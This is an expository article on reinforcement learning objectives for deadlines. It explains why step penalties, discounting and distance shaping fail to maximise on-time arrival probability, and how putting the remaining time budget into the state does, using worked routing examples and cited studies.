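# Reinforcement learning for deadlines: maximising the probability of reaching a goal within a time budget

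## Expected return and the probability of arriving on time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing the results and collecting numerical rewards. The usual aim is to maximise the average total reward. A traveller with a flight to catch, however, needs to maximise the probability of reaching the airport in time, or the on-time probability. A short average journey is of little use if one journey in five ends after the gate has closed. On-time probability needs separate treatment because the way of travelling with the best average time may not have the best chance of meeting the deadline.

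### States, rewards and values

At each step, the environment is in some state, which describes the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a forecast of what comes next. The agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Both the reward and the new state are usually partly random. This model is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. For a driver in a city, the state could be the current junction, the action could be the choice of the next road, and the reward could be minus one for each minute spent on that road. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

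Many tasks consist of separate attempts, called episodes, each of which begins in a starting state and ends in a terminal state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0, so nothing after it can change the total reward. The driver's terminal state is the destination. An episode's length is generally random, and this randomness becomes the main concern when there is a deadline.

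The return, G, is the total reward of an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. If every episode is sure to end, γ can be 1, and the return is the sum of the rewards.

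The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. "Expected" has its statistical meaning throughout: the average over all the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability. Since the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. For the best possible policy this gives the Bellman equation:

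V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. For each action, the equation adds the average immediate reward to the average discounted value of the next state, and V(s) is the largest of these totals. A terminal state has value 0. If the probabilities are known, value iteration can compute the values by starting from a guess for every V(s) and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers settle. Reinforcement learning is mostly used when the probabilities are unknown and the agent has to estimate values from experience.

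The equation relies on the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. At each junction, a driver who wants the shortest average journey needs to know only the mean remaining time to the destination by each road. The minutes already spent are the same whichever road the driver takes next, so they don't affect the choice.

### The two objectives

The ordinary objective is to choose the policy that maximises

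E[G],

the expected return. The threshold objective is to choose the policy that maximises

P(G ≥ ρ),

the probability that the return is at least some fixed number ρ. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, sets the two against each other in this form, under the name "reliable reinforcement learning" for the threshold version.

Murphy treats maximising expected return, E[G], as a case of maximising expected utility, where utility is a number expressing how good an outcome is. Maximising P(G ≥ ρ) is also a case of it, with a utility of 1 for every return of at least ρ and 0 for every other. An extra unit of return always adds the same utility under E[G], but under P(G ≥ ρ) it adds utility only if it lifts the total from below ρ to ρ or above.

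Travel time turns the threshold objective into a deadline. Let every step earn a reward of minus the time it takes, and let γ be 1. Write T for the arrival time, the random time at which the policy first reaches the goal, and b for the time budget. The return is then G = −T. Setting ρ = −b, the condition G ≥ ρ says that −T ≥ −b, which is the same as T ≤ b. Hence

P(G ≥ ρ) = P(T ≤ b),

which is the on-time probability. Maximising E[G] with the same rewards means minimising the mean arrival time E[T].

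*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) defines both goals as yes-or-no questions about an MDP whose actions have positive whole-number lengths. The expectation problem is whether some policy reaches the target with a mean journey length of at most a number ℓ. The percentile problem is whether some policy reaches the target within ℓ with probability at least α. Finding the policy with the highest on-time probability means finding the largest α for which the answer is yes.

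In their definition, a journey that never reaches the target has infinite length. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of never arriving, its mean arrival time is therefore infinite, however fast its other journeys are, and the mean cannot distinguish it from a policy that never arrives at all. The on-time probability counts journeys that never arrive as failures, so this chance lowers it by only a thousandth.

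### Two routes to the same place

A driver can take a highway or a back road. The highway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 there is a jam and it takes 45 minutes. The back road always takes 28 minutes.

With a reward of −1 per minute, the Bellman equation at the starting point takes the larger of two expected returns. The highway's expected return is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−45) = −25, and the back road's is −28. A policy that maximises expected return therefore always takes the highway.

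If the driver has 30 minutes, the back road is the better choice because it is always on time, while the highway is on time only 80% of the time. If the driver has 25 minutes, the highway is better because it is still on time 80% of the time, while the back road is always late. The better route depends on the budget, even though each route's mean travel time is the same in both cases.

| Time budget | Highway on time | Back road on time | Better choice |
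|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | 0% | 0% | Neither |
| 20 to under 28 minutes | 80% | 0% | Highway |
| 28 to under 45 minutes | 80% | 100% | Back road |
| 45 minutes or more | 100% | 100% | Either |

The highway is 3 minutes faster on average because it saves 8 minutes over the back road with probability 0.8, an average saving of 6.4 minutes, and loses 17 minutes with probability 0.2, an average loss of 3.4 minutes. A driver with a 30-minute deadline doesn't need the 8-minute saving, since the back road takes only 28 minutes, but will be late if the highway takes 17 minutes longer.

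Andonov and Yang (2018), in *A New Formulation of The Shortest Path Problem with On-Time Arrival Reliability*, use a similar pair of routes. The first takes 40, 50, 60 or 70 minutes with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and has a mean of 49. The second takes 50 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2, and has a mean of 52. The second route is better for someone who must arrive within an hour, because it is never late, while the first is late one time in ten. If the traveller has only 40 minutes, the first route is better, because it arrives on time with probability 0.5 and the second always takes at least 50 minutes.

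Randour and colleagues give an example with more steps, in which a commuter can cycle, drive or take the train. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving has the lowest mean time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train is punctual with probability 0.9, and the trip then takes 37 minutes. If the train is late and the commuter waits, it comes within the next 3 minutes with probability 0.9, for a total of 40 minutes. Taking the train and waiting once therefore meets a 40-minute deadline with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The commuter can also give up on a late train, go home and take the car or the bicycle, so the choice is between policies that specify what to do in each situation.

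Randour and colleagues recommend the percentile problem to people who are averse to risk. That is right for the commuter and for the driver with 30 minutes, but it does not hold in general. Maximising the on-time probability leads to caution when a safe option fits the budget and to gambling when none does. If the back road always took 24 minutes, it would have a lower mean than the highway and no variation, but a driver with 22 minutes would still have to gamble on the highway.

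A high expected score does guarantee a minimum probability of success, though that minimum can be very low. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a bound for agents that must satisfy a formal specification. Give each run a score U that is zero or negative whenever the run breaks the specification, and let U* be the highest score any run can reach. Successful runs contribute at most U* each and failed runs contribute nothing positive, so the probability of success is at least E[U]/U*. For the driver with 30 minutes, let the score be the number of minutes to spare, or 0 for a late arrival. The highway's expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the back road's is 2, with U* = 10. The bound is therefore 80% for the highway, which equals its on-time probability, but only 20% for the back road, which is always on time. The worse route has four times the expected score.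 *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* also notes that a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin and sometimes fails can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly.

Travellers often choose the probability first and then look for the time budget that achieves it. To be 95% sure of arriving on time, the driver must allow 45 minutes for the highway but only 28 for the back road. If 80% is good enough, 20 minutes is enough for the highway. The general problem is to maximise a quantile of the return, a level that the return reaches with a chosen probability. Farhi lists this quantile among the standard measures of risk under its financial name, value at risk.

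### Where the problem arises, and its many names

Routing is the oldest and most studied application in this literature. Niknami and Samaranayake (2014), in *Tractable Pathfinding for the Stochastic On-Time Arrival Problem*, give missed flights, late arrivals at meetings and missed delivery deadlines as reasons for wanting more than the route with the lowest expected travel time. *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks* (2018) applies the on-time arrival objective to public transport, where most trip planners offer the connection with the lowest expected time.

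Real-time control systems have stricter requirements for meeting deadlines. In *Hard-Real-Time Routing in Probabilistic Graphs to Minimize Expected Delay* (2023), a traveller going from home to the airport must arrive within one hour even if every road takes its maximum time. The probability of arriving on time must therefore be 1, provided the stated maximum delays are correct, and average duration matters only when choosing among strategies that meet this requirement.

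Robots can face deadlines while they are still planning. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) deals with a robot that has several outline plans and must work out at least one in full before time runs out. The reward is 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Time spent exploring an unpromising plan lowers the chance of success.

The threshold can be a quantity other than time. Farhi mentions games in which a player must collect a minimum number of points to enter the next stage. Points beyond the minimum do not help the player advance, so the goal is to maximise the probability of reaching the minimum. Farhi also mentions delivering messages in a network within a set time, where the threshold is again a deadline.

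Transport research, operations research and computer science have studied this objective under different names, so searching for only one of them will miss much of the work. In transport it is the stochastic on-time arrival problem, often shortened to SOTA. In the theory of algorithms, *Stochastic Shortest Paths Via Quasi-convex Maximization* (Nikolova, Kelner and colleagues, 2006) treated it as a shortest-path problem with random road lengths and a deadline. Planning research uses the term "risk-sensitive MDP" for a model in which the aim is to maximise the probability that the cumulative cost stays within a threshold. *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, 2014) credits this model to Yu, Lin and Yan in 1998. The term can be confusing because "risk-sensitive" more often refers to other criteria, such as a penalty on the variance of the return.

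Researchers who verify computer systems use the term "percentile queries", as in Randour, Raskin and Sankur's *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014), and the papers they cite also use "threshold probability", "target values" and "probabilistic goal". In reinforcement learning, Cao, Guo and colleagues place the learning method of *Maximizing the Probability of Arriving on Time* (2017) in a line of work on the "probability tail model". *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its terms from the statistics of lifetimes. Its central quantity is the survival probability P(T > t), the chance that the agent has not yet reached the goal after t steps, so the on-time probability for a budget of t is 1 − P(T > t).

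## Why step penalties, discounting and shaped rewards miss the deadline objective

To make a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the on-time probability, a designer has to choose rewards whose expected return ranks policies by that probability. The usual rewards for goal-reaching tasks don't do this. Designers typically penalise every step, discount a reward for success, or reward the agent for getting closer to the goal, and many combine these. *GLST* (2026), for example, trains a navigating robot with a progress reward, a constant penalty per step and a bonus on arrival.

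Suppose an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal and can take either of two paths. The long path takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The short path takes 5 steps but succeeds only 90% of the time, and after a failure the agent never reaches the goal. The long path is more likely to get the agent to the goal on time, so a reward that matches the deadline objective must make it the better choice.

### Penalties for every step

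An undiscounted penalty of 1 per step minimises the mean arrival time, which is also a sum over deadlines:

E[T] = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …

The expected arrival time E[T] equals the sum of P(T > t) over t = 0, 1, 2, …, because a run that arrives at step T satisfies T > t for exactly T values of t, from 0 to T − 1. Each term P(T > t) is the probability of missing a deadline of t steps. Minimising expected arrival time, as a step penalty does, therefore gives equal weight to the probability of missing each possible deadline, although the task has only one.

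A step penalty is sensible when shorter is simply better. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) trains an agent to find proofs in Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, with a penalty of 1 for each proof step, as in the theorem-proving system AlphaProof. Loops and diverging proof attempts accumulate large penalties, so the agent also has a reason to finish.

In the example, a pure step penalty happens to give the right answer, because the short path sometimes never arrives and its mean arrival time is infinite. In practice, though, training episodes end at some limit, and designers add a bonus for success. Let the episode end at the budget b, let success pay R and let each step cost c. The expected return is then

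R · P(T ≤ b) − c · E[min(T, b)].

The long path returns R − 20c. The short path takes 6.5 steps on average, since a failed run uses all 20 steps, and returns 0.9R − 6.5c. The long path has the higher return only if R is more than 135 times c. With a bonus of R = 100 and a penalty of c = 1, the agent takes the short path, which saves 13.5 steps on average but lowers the probability of success by ten percentage points.

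The penalty does more damage if the agent can end the episode by failing. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study a process that must reach a target before it enters a forbidden region. They show that combining a success bonus with a per-step penalty trades off reaching the target against ending the run quickly, and that the size of the bonus sets the balance. With a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 1, a 20-step path that is certain to reach the target returns −10, while a crash on the first step returns −1, so the agent gets a higher return by crashing.

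Chatterjee and colleagues also warn against shifting rewards by a constant. With a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for every other step, the best policy maximises the probability of success, provided that every episode ends in one or the other. Adding 1 to every reward makes success worth 2, failure 0 and each step in between 1, so the best policy then delays both endings for as long as possible. The shift changes the best policy because longer episodes collect the extra 1 more often, and it would be harmless if all episodes had the same length.

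### Discounting as a random deadline

Many designers avoid step penalties and instead give a single reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γ per step. A run that arrives at step T is then worth γ^T, and one that never arrives is worth 0, so the value of a policy is E[γ^T].

This formula assumes that the agent collects the reward only once. If the episode continues after arrival and every visit to the goal earns the reward again, the return measures discounted visits to the goal. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) recovers the discounted value of the first arrival by dividing the discounted visits to the goal when starting from a given state by the discounted visits when starting from the goal itself.

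E[γ^T] turns out to be an average of on-time probabilities. The geometric series gives

γ^T = (1 − γ)γ^T + (1 − γ)γ^(T+1) + (1 − γ)γ^(T+2) + …

The right-hand side contains the term (1 − γ)γ^k for every whole number k that is at least T. In other words, it adds up (1 − γ)γ^k over all the deadlines k that the run would have met. Averaging over runs gives

E[γ^T] = Σ (1 − γ)γ^k P(T ≤ k), with k running from 0 to infinity.

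The weights (1 − γ)γ^k form a geometric distribution, which describes a random deadline with the same chance, 1 − γ, of arriving at each step. Discounting therefore maximises the probability of reaching the goal by such a deadline. Chatterjee and colleagues derive the same result, but they describe the goal as being reached strictly before the deadline, while the sum also includes reaching it exactly on the deadline.

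For some tasks this is the right objective. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists random termination by an outside cause as a situation where the discount factor describes something real, but adds that a constant γ may be inaccurate if termination depends on the state or the agent's actions. The equivalence also extends to other rewards. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the discounted return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the expected reward at a single geometrically random time.

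A flight leaves at a fixed time, but discounting is equivalent to a random deadline. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, that deadline averages 99 steps. If the actual deadline is 20 steps, discounting puts only 0.8% of the weight on it, 18.2% on shorter deadlines and 81.0% on longer ones.

The long path has a discounted value of 0.99^20 = 0.818 and the short path 0.9 × 0.99^5 = 0.856, so the agent takes the short path even though it is less reliable. The short path gains 0.120 from random deadlines of 5 to 19 steps, which the long path can't meet. The long path gains only 0.082 from deadlines of 20 steps or more, where its probability of success is 0.1 higher.

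Discounting can also make an agent gamble even when every path reaches the goal. For example, a policy that always takes 20 steps and one that takes 1 or 39 steps with equal probability both average 20 steps, so an undiscounted step penalty scores them equally. At γ = 0.99, the steady policy is worth 0.818 and the gamble 0.833, although the gamble meets a 20-step deadline only half the time. The gamble is worth more because γ^T drops fastest when T is small, so arriving 19 steps early gains more than arriving 19 steps late loses.

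### Discounted step penalties

Combining a step penalty with a discount factor gives the random-deadline objective again. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, show that if each step before success costs 1, the value of a policy is

V = −Σ γ^t P(T > t), with t running from 0 to infinity.

The paper numbers arrival times from 0, so an agent that arrives on its first step receives no penalty. The formula is the same if T counts steps from 1 and every step, including the last, carries a penalty of 1. The paper uses this formula as the basis for learning the whole distribution of arrival times.

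Without discounting, this is the sum for the mean arrival time with a minus sign. With discounting, the probability of missing a short deadline counts for more than the probability of missing a long one. A run that arrives at step T pays 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Hence

V = −(1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ).

V rises exactly when E[γ^T] rises, so a discounted step penalty and a discounted success reward rank policies in the same order. In the example, the long path has a value of −18.2 and the short path −14.4. Never arriving has a value of −100, compared with −∞ without discounting. A designer who adds γ = 0.99 to a step penalty for technical reasons therefore greatly reduces the penalty for failure, which in this example changes the preferred path from the long one to the short one.

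### How much a discounted value reveals about a deadline

A high discounted value does guarantee some probability of arriving by a given step. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use discounted values to choose exploration goals that an agent can actually reach, and prove that for every number of steps n

P(T ≤ n) ≥ V − γ^(n+1),

where V = E[γ^T]. The proof splits the runs into two groups. A run that arrives by step n contributes at most 1 to the average, and any other run contributes at most γ^(n+1). So if P stands for P(T ≤ n), V is at most P + γ^(n+1)(1 − P). Solving for P gives a slightly sharper bound, (V − γ^(n+1)) / (1 − γ^(n+1)), and the simpler one follows from it. Neither needs deterministic dynamics.

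For a 20-step deadline at γ = 0.99, however, γ^(n+1) is 0.810, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the policy's value is above 0.810. Even the sharper bound guarantees only a 4.3% chance of arriving on time for the long path, which is always on time, and 24.3% for the short path, which is on time 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing n large enough that γ^(n+1) is at most V/2, which guarantees a probability of at least V/2. For the long path, this guarantees a 41% chance of reaching the goal within 88 steps. That is good enough for their purpose of discarding unreachable goals, but far too loose for a deadline.

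### Choosing a discount factor for a deadline

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues observe in *C-Learning* (2020) that discount factors close to 1 encourage safe policies and those close to 0 encourage fast ones. This suggests tuning γ until the agent behaves well. In the example, any γ above 0.993 makes the long path the better choice.

The right γ depends on which paths the agent is choosing between. Keep the deadline at 20 steps and suppose that the short path succeeds 99% of the time. The certain 20-step path is still better, but the agent takes it only if γ is above 0.9993. Suppose that elsewhere in the same task the agent must choose between a 5-step path that succeeds 90% of the time and a certain path of 21 steps. The certain path always arrives one step late, so the agent should take the short one, but it does so only if γ is below 0.9934. No single discount factor gives the right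 answer in both places. As γ approaches 1, E[γ^T] approaches the probability of ever arriving, so the agent will accept a path that is sure to be late.

The conflict disappears if the episode ends at the deadline and a late arrival earns nothing. The return is then γ^T for runs with T ≤ b and 0 for all others. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case for language models that solve mathematics problems. Each step is one token (a word or piece of a word), the episode ends after at most H tokens, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer within the limit. With γ slightly below 1 it is approximately

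p − (1 − γ) p L,

where p is that probability and L is the mean length of the successful runs. The first term dominates when γ is close enough to 1. The best policy then maximises the probability of success within the limit and, among policies that tie, takes the fewest steps.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Ayoub and colleagues give a small example in which one policy always succeeds after three or four steps and another succeeds with probability p after two. If γ is too low, the unreliable policy has the higher discounted return. A general rule comes from comparing a policy that arrives at the last moment with a less reliable one that, when it succeeds, does so on its first step. With a 20-step deadline, γ must be above about 0.9995 to ensure that the agent never gives up a full percentage point of on-time probability for speed. Longer deadlines need γ even closer to 1.

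They found that discounting could shorten responses without lowering accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5 7B answered 91.06% correctly without discounting and 91.07% with it, while its average response fell from 218 tokens to 170. The accuracies are this close partly because of how they chose γ. Among the discounted runs whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's, they reported the one with the shortest responses. When they varied γ for a smaller model, lower values kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy. They also warn that a model that changes too quickly under discounting can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they add a penalty that keeps each update small.

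### Rewards for getting closer

A reward that comes only on arrival gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from until it happens to reach the goal. Designers therefore often add rewards based on the distance to the goal, which is called reward shaping. How this affects the probability of meeting the deadline depends on the formula for the added reward.

The simplest version subtracts the agent's current distance to the goal from its reward at every step. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm on a task with this reward and adds a one-time bonus for success, partly to offset the extra penalty for going around obstacles. Suppose an agent starts at distance 5 and has 20 steps. If it heads straight for the goal and gets stuck behind an obstacle at distance 1, its distances over the 20 steps add up to 26. If it spends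 10 steps going around at distance 5 and then walks to the goal, it arrives at step 15 with a total of 60. With a success bonus below 34, the agent gets more total reward by staying stuck.

Paying for progress avoids this. Let d(s) be the distance from state s to the goal, and let each step pay the old distance minus the new one. Without discounting, all the intermediate distances cancel, and an episode of N steps pays

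d(s₀) − d(s_N).

Such a sum telescopes, so neither the speed of the approach nor any detours change the total. The terms cancel only if the reward treats movement towards and away from the goal alike. The robot arm's reward includes a further term that rewards every reduction in distance without penalising increases, so the arm can collect this term twice by moving away and coming back, although each extra step also incurs the distance penalty. GLST gives a reward only when the robot gets closer to the goal than ever before, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

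With discounting, the differences no longer cancel exactly, because each distance appears once with one power of γ and once with the next. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points this out for a task unrelated to deadlines and gives the standard remedy, potential-based shaping. This adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, such as minus the distance. The discounted total shaping reward is then γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is 0 wherever an episode can end, this total is the same for every run from the same start, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best. For the same reason, it cannot correct a wrong objective, and an agent trained on a discounted success reward still plans for a random deadline.

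### Deadline-safe rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed a shaped reward for deadlines in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish a deadline-safe policy, which reaches the target within the deadline from every possible starting point, from an "as soon as possible" policy, which reaches it in the shortest time any policy can achieve. If the target is one step away and the deadline is two steps, an agent that waits for one step and then moves is deadline-safe but not as fast as possible.

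They also claim that whenever a deadline-safe policy exists, every fastest policy is deadline-safe. Their proof is that if the fastest policy misses the deadline, no other policy can meet it. This is correct under their definitions, where the current state and action fully determine the next state. The claim fails when travel times are random and "fastest" means fastest on average. With a 30-minute budget, the back road from the earlier example is always on time, while the highway is faster on average but late one time in five. The claim would still hold if "fastest" meant arriving first in every possible outcome, but such a policy usually doesn't exist, because the driver would have to know in advance whether there will be a jam.

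Liu and colleagues also argue that distance shaping pushes an agent to hurry when it only needs to be on time. In their example, the goal is three steps away and the deadline is five steps. The agent receives 10 for being at the goal at the deadline and, at every other step, a reward equal to the reduction in its distance to the goal. The argument holds with discounting, because early progress is worth more than late progress. Without discounting, which is the setting they use for their own reward, the shaping rewards add up to the total reduction in distance, regardless of when it happens. An agent that arrives at step 3 or step 4 therefore collects 13. One that arrives at step 5 collects 12, but only because the 10 replaces the reward for progress on the last step. Shaping distorts failed runs more seriously, since an agent that ends close to the goal earns more than one that ends far away,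 although both miss the deadline.

The paper's own reward removes both effects by later giving back the distance penalties. At each step before arrival, the agent loses an amount equal to its distance from the target. On arrival it receives 10, and it gets back all its penalties over the remaining steps. If it hasn't arrived by the deadline, it gets back its penalties and loses 10. In the example, an agent that goes straight to the goal loses 2 and then 1, receives 10 on the third step, and gets back 1.5 on each of the last two, for a total of 10. An agent that never moves loses 3 on each of the first four steps and receives 12 − 10 = 2 on the last, for a total of −10.

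Every on-time run is therefore worth 10 and every other run −10. If P is the on-time probability, the value of a policy is

10P − 10(1 − P) = 20P − 10,

so maximising the value maximises P, with random dynamics as well as deterministic ones. The formula also converts errors: a policy whose value is within 1 of the best possible has an on-time probability within 5 percentage points of the best. The instalments must add up to exactly what the agent has paid. Read literally, the published formula divides a fixed sum by a shrinking number of remaining steps, which would pay back too much. The design also needs a larger state, because the reward now depends on the time left, the rewards so far and whether the agent has already arrived.

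Liu and colleagues compared this reward with two others. One came from signal temporal logic, a formal language for timed requirements, and measured how strongly a run satisfied the specification. They believe it encourages speed. The other used the distances to the target and to the obstacle. They tested all three on a motor that had to turn to a given angle while avoiding an unsafe region, and on the more complex problem of controlling the orientation of a rigid body such as a satellite. The table gives the percentage of test runs that reached the target by the deadline and, where there was an unsafe region, stayed out of it.

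| Task | Deadline (steps) | Compensating reward | Temporal-logic reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, with unsafe region | 15 | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| | 20 | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
| | 30 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| Orientation, target only | 15 | 63.6% | 51.5% | 8.8% |
| | 20 | 81.6% | 76.1% | 7.8% |
| | 30 | 96.9% | 95.2% | 10.2% |
| Orientation, with unsafe region | 15 | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
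| | 20 | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| | 30 | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

The compensating reward did best in every setting, by up to 12 percentage points at the tightest deadline, but its lead over the temporal-logic reward nearly vanished for the motor at 30 steps. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent trying to reach the goal quickly rarely misses a generous deadline. But their result about fastest policies makes it hard to attribute the gap at 15 steps to a difference in objectives. If the dynamics are deterministic, a perfectly trained fastest policy meets the deadline from every starting point where any policy can. The gap more likely reflects how well each agent had learned by the end of training, and it did narrow during training in the orientation task without an unsafe region.

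The agent trained with the distance reward seems hardly to have learned to reach the target. It was on time in at most 16% of runs, whereas an agent that had learned to rush would have done well at 30 steps, so these results also have little to do with hurrying. The experiments are good evidence that the compensating reward is easier to learn from than these two alternatives, but they don't test the case where speed and punctuality conflict, which requires randomness.

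### The exact reward

The simplest correct design pays 1 if the agent first reaches the goal at or before step b, pays 0 for everything else, and uses no discounting. The return of each run is then 1 or 0, and the expected value of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1:

E[G] = 1 · P(T ≤ b) + 0 · P(T > b) = P(T ≤ b).

The same design can be written as an unusual discount curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats the discount at time t as the probability that the task has not ended by then. A constant chance of ending gives ordinary exponential discounting. Uncertainty about that chance can give a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then slowly. A deadline b known in advance gives a step, so rewards keep their full value up to b and have none afterwards.

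Naderian and colleagues build their method on the probability of reaching a goal in at most h steps, and their equation for computing it has no discount factor. The agent has to know how many steps remain, because the best action can change with that number. With 20 steps left, the long path reaches the goal in time with probability 1 and the short path with probability 0.9. With 19 left, the long path's probability drops to 0 while the short path's stays at 0.9.

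Rewarding only on-time arrival makes rewards rare. As Liu and colleagues note, the more states between the start and the goal, the less likely an untrained agent is to arrive by chance and learn anything. But the differences between actions can be much larger than under discounting. Naderian and colleagues describe a goal 5 steps away and a wrong first move that makes the trip 7 steps long. At γ = 0.99, the two first moves have values of 0.951 and 0.932, so a small estimation error can hide which is better. With 5 steps left, their on-time probabilities are 1 and 0. With 7 or more steps left, both are 1, so the objective doesn't favour the quicker route.

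## Putting the remaining budget into the state

Even with the exact reward, an agent that chooses actions from its position alone cannot maximise the on-time probability, because the best action can depend on the time left. Adding the remaining budget to the state makes the deadline problem an ordinary Markov decision process. The pair of position and remaining budget is called the augmented state.

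### A trip with two legs

A traveller has 30 minutes for a trip with two legs. The first leg takes 10 or 20 minutes with equal probability. For the second leg, the traveller can take a fast road or a slow road. The fast road takes 8 minutes with probability 0.7 and 25 minutes with probability 0.3, while the slow road always takes 15.

If the first leg takes 10 minutes, 20 remain. The slow road is then certain to be on time, and the fast road is on time with probability 0.7. If the first leg takes 20 minutes, only 10 remain, so the slow road is always late and the fast road still succeeds with probability 0.7. A traveller who looks at the clock takes the slow road in the first case and the fast road in the second, and arrives on time with probability

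0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

A traveller without a clock has to treat both cases alike. Always taking the fast road gives an on-time probability of 0.70, always taking the slow road gives 0.50, and tossing a coin gives something in between, so the best policy that ignores the clock is to always take the fast road. This policy also has the shortest mean time, because the fast road averages 13.1 minutes. Looking at the clock lengthens the average trip from 28.1 to 29.05 minutes but halves the probability of being late.

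Hou and colleagues illustrate the same dependence by advising risk-taking while little of the budget is gone and caution near the limit. Their advice suits problems where there is enough time to recover from a failed early gamble. In the two-leg trip, the traveller should do the opposite and gamble only after a slow first leg. Neither pattern is a general rule, so the policy has to be worked out for each budget.

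### The augmented Bellman equation

Let V(s, b) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s within a remaining budget of b. V is 1 at the goal when b is zero or more, and 0 in every state when b is negative.

Suppose that the agent takes action a, which uses up a time τ and leads to state s′. Both may be random. The arrival time counted from s is τ plus the time the agent still needs from s′, so the agent meets the deadline exactly when the rest of the trip takes at most b − τ. The best continuation achieves this with probability V(s′, b − τ). The agent can choose the best continuation for each outcome separately, because it observes s′ and τ before it acts again. Averaging over the outcomes gives the on-time probability of action a, and choosing the best action gives

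V(s, b) = maxₐ E[V(s′, b − τ)].

Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this equation has no reward or discount factor. It subtracts elapsed time from the remaining budget, whereas a step penalty would subtract it from the value.

The derivation assumes that the distribution of τ and s′ depends only on the current state and action. If a jam on the first leg made a jam on the second more likely, the state would have to record the jam as well. Farhi avoids this complication in a routing model by assuming that travel times on different roads are independent.

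For the two-leg trip, the calculation starts at the midpoint. With less than 8 minutes left, neither road is quick enough and V is 0. From 8 to just under 15 minutes, the fast road is best and V is 0.7. From 15 minutes on, the slow road is certain and V is 1. At the start there is no choice to make, so

V(start, b) = 0.5 V(midpoint, b − 10) + 0.5 V(midpoint, b − 20).

With b = 30, this is 0.5 × V(midpoint, 20) + 0.5 × V(midpoint, 10) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, as before. The same formula applies to every other budget.

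| Time budget | Best policy with a clock | Best policy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 18 to under 25 minutes | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 25 to under 28 minutes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 28 to under 35 minutes | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 35 minutes or more | 1 | 1 |

Knowing the remaining time helps only when the budget is at least 28 minutes but less than 35. With a smaller budget, a trip with a 20-minute first leg can't finish on time, so only the choice after a 10-minute first leg matters. With 35 minutes or more, taking the slow road always meets the deadline.

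The table can also be read in reverse to find the smallest budget for a required on-time probability, which is 28 minutes for 80% and 35 minutes for 95%. More generally, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) shows that maximising a quantile of reward is equivalent to solving a series of threshold-probability problems.

### Why the values are probabilities

Naderian and colleagues prove the equation for the case where every action takes one step. Their state consists of the ordinary state, the goal and the number of steps left. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. This is the exact reward described earlier, so without discounting, each value is the probability of reaching the goal on time.

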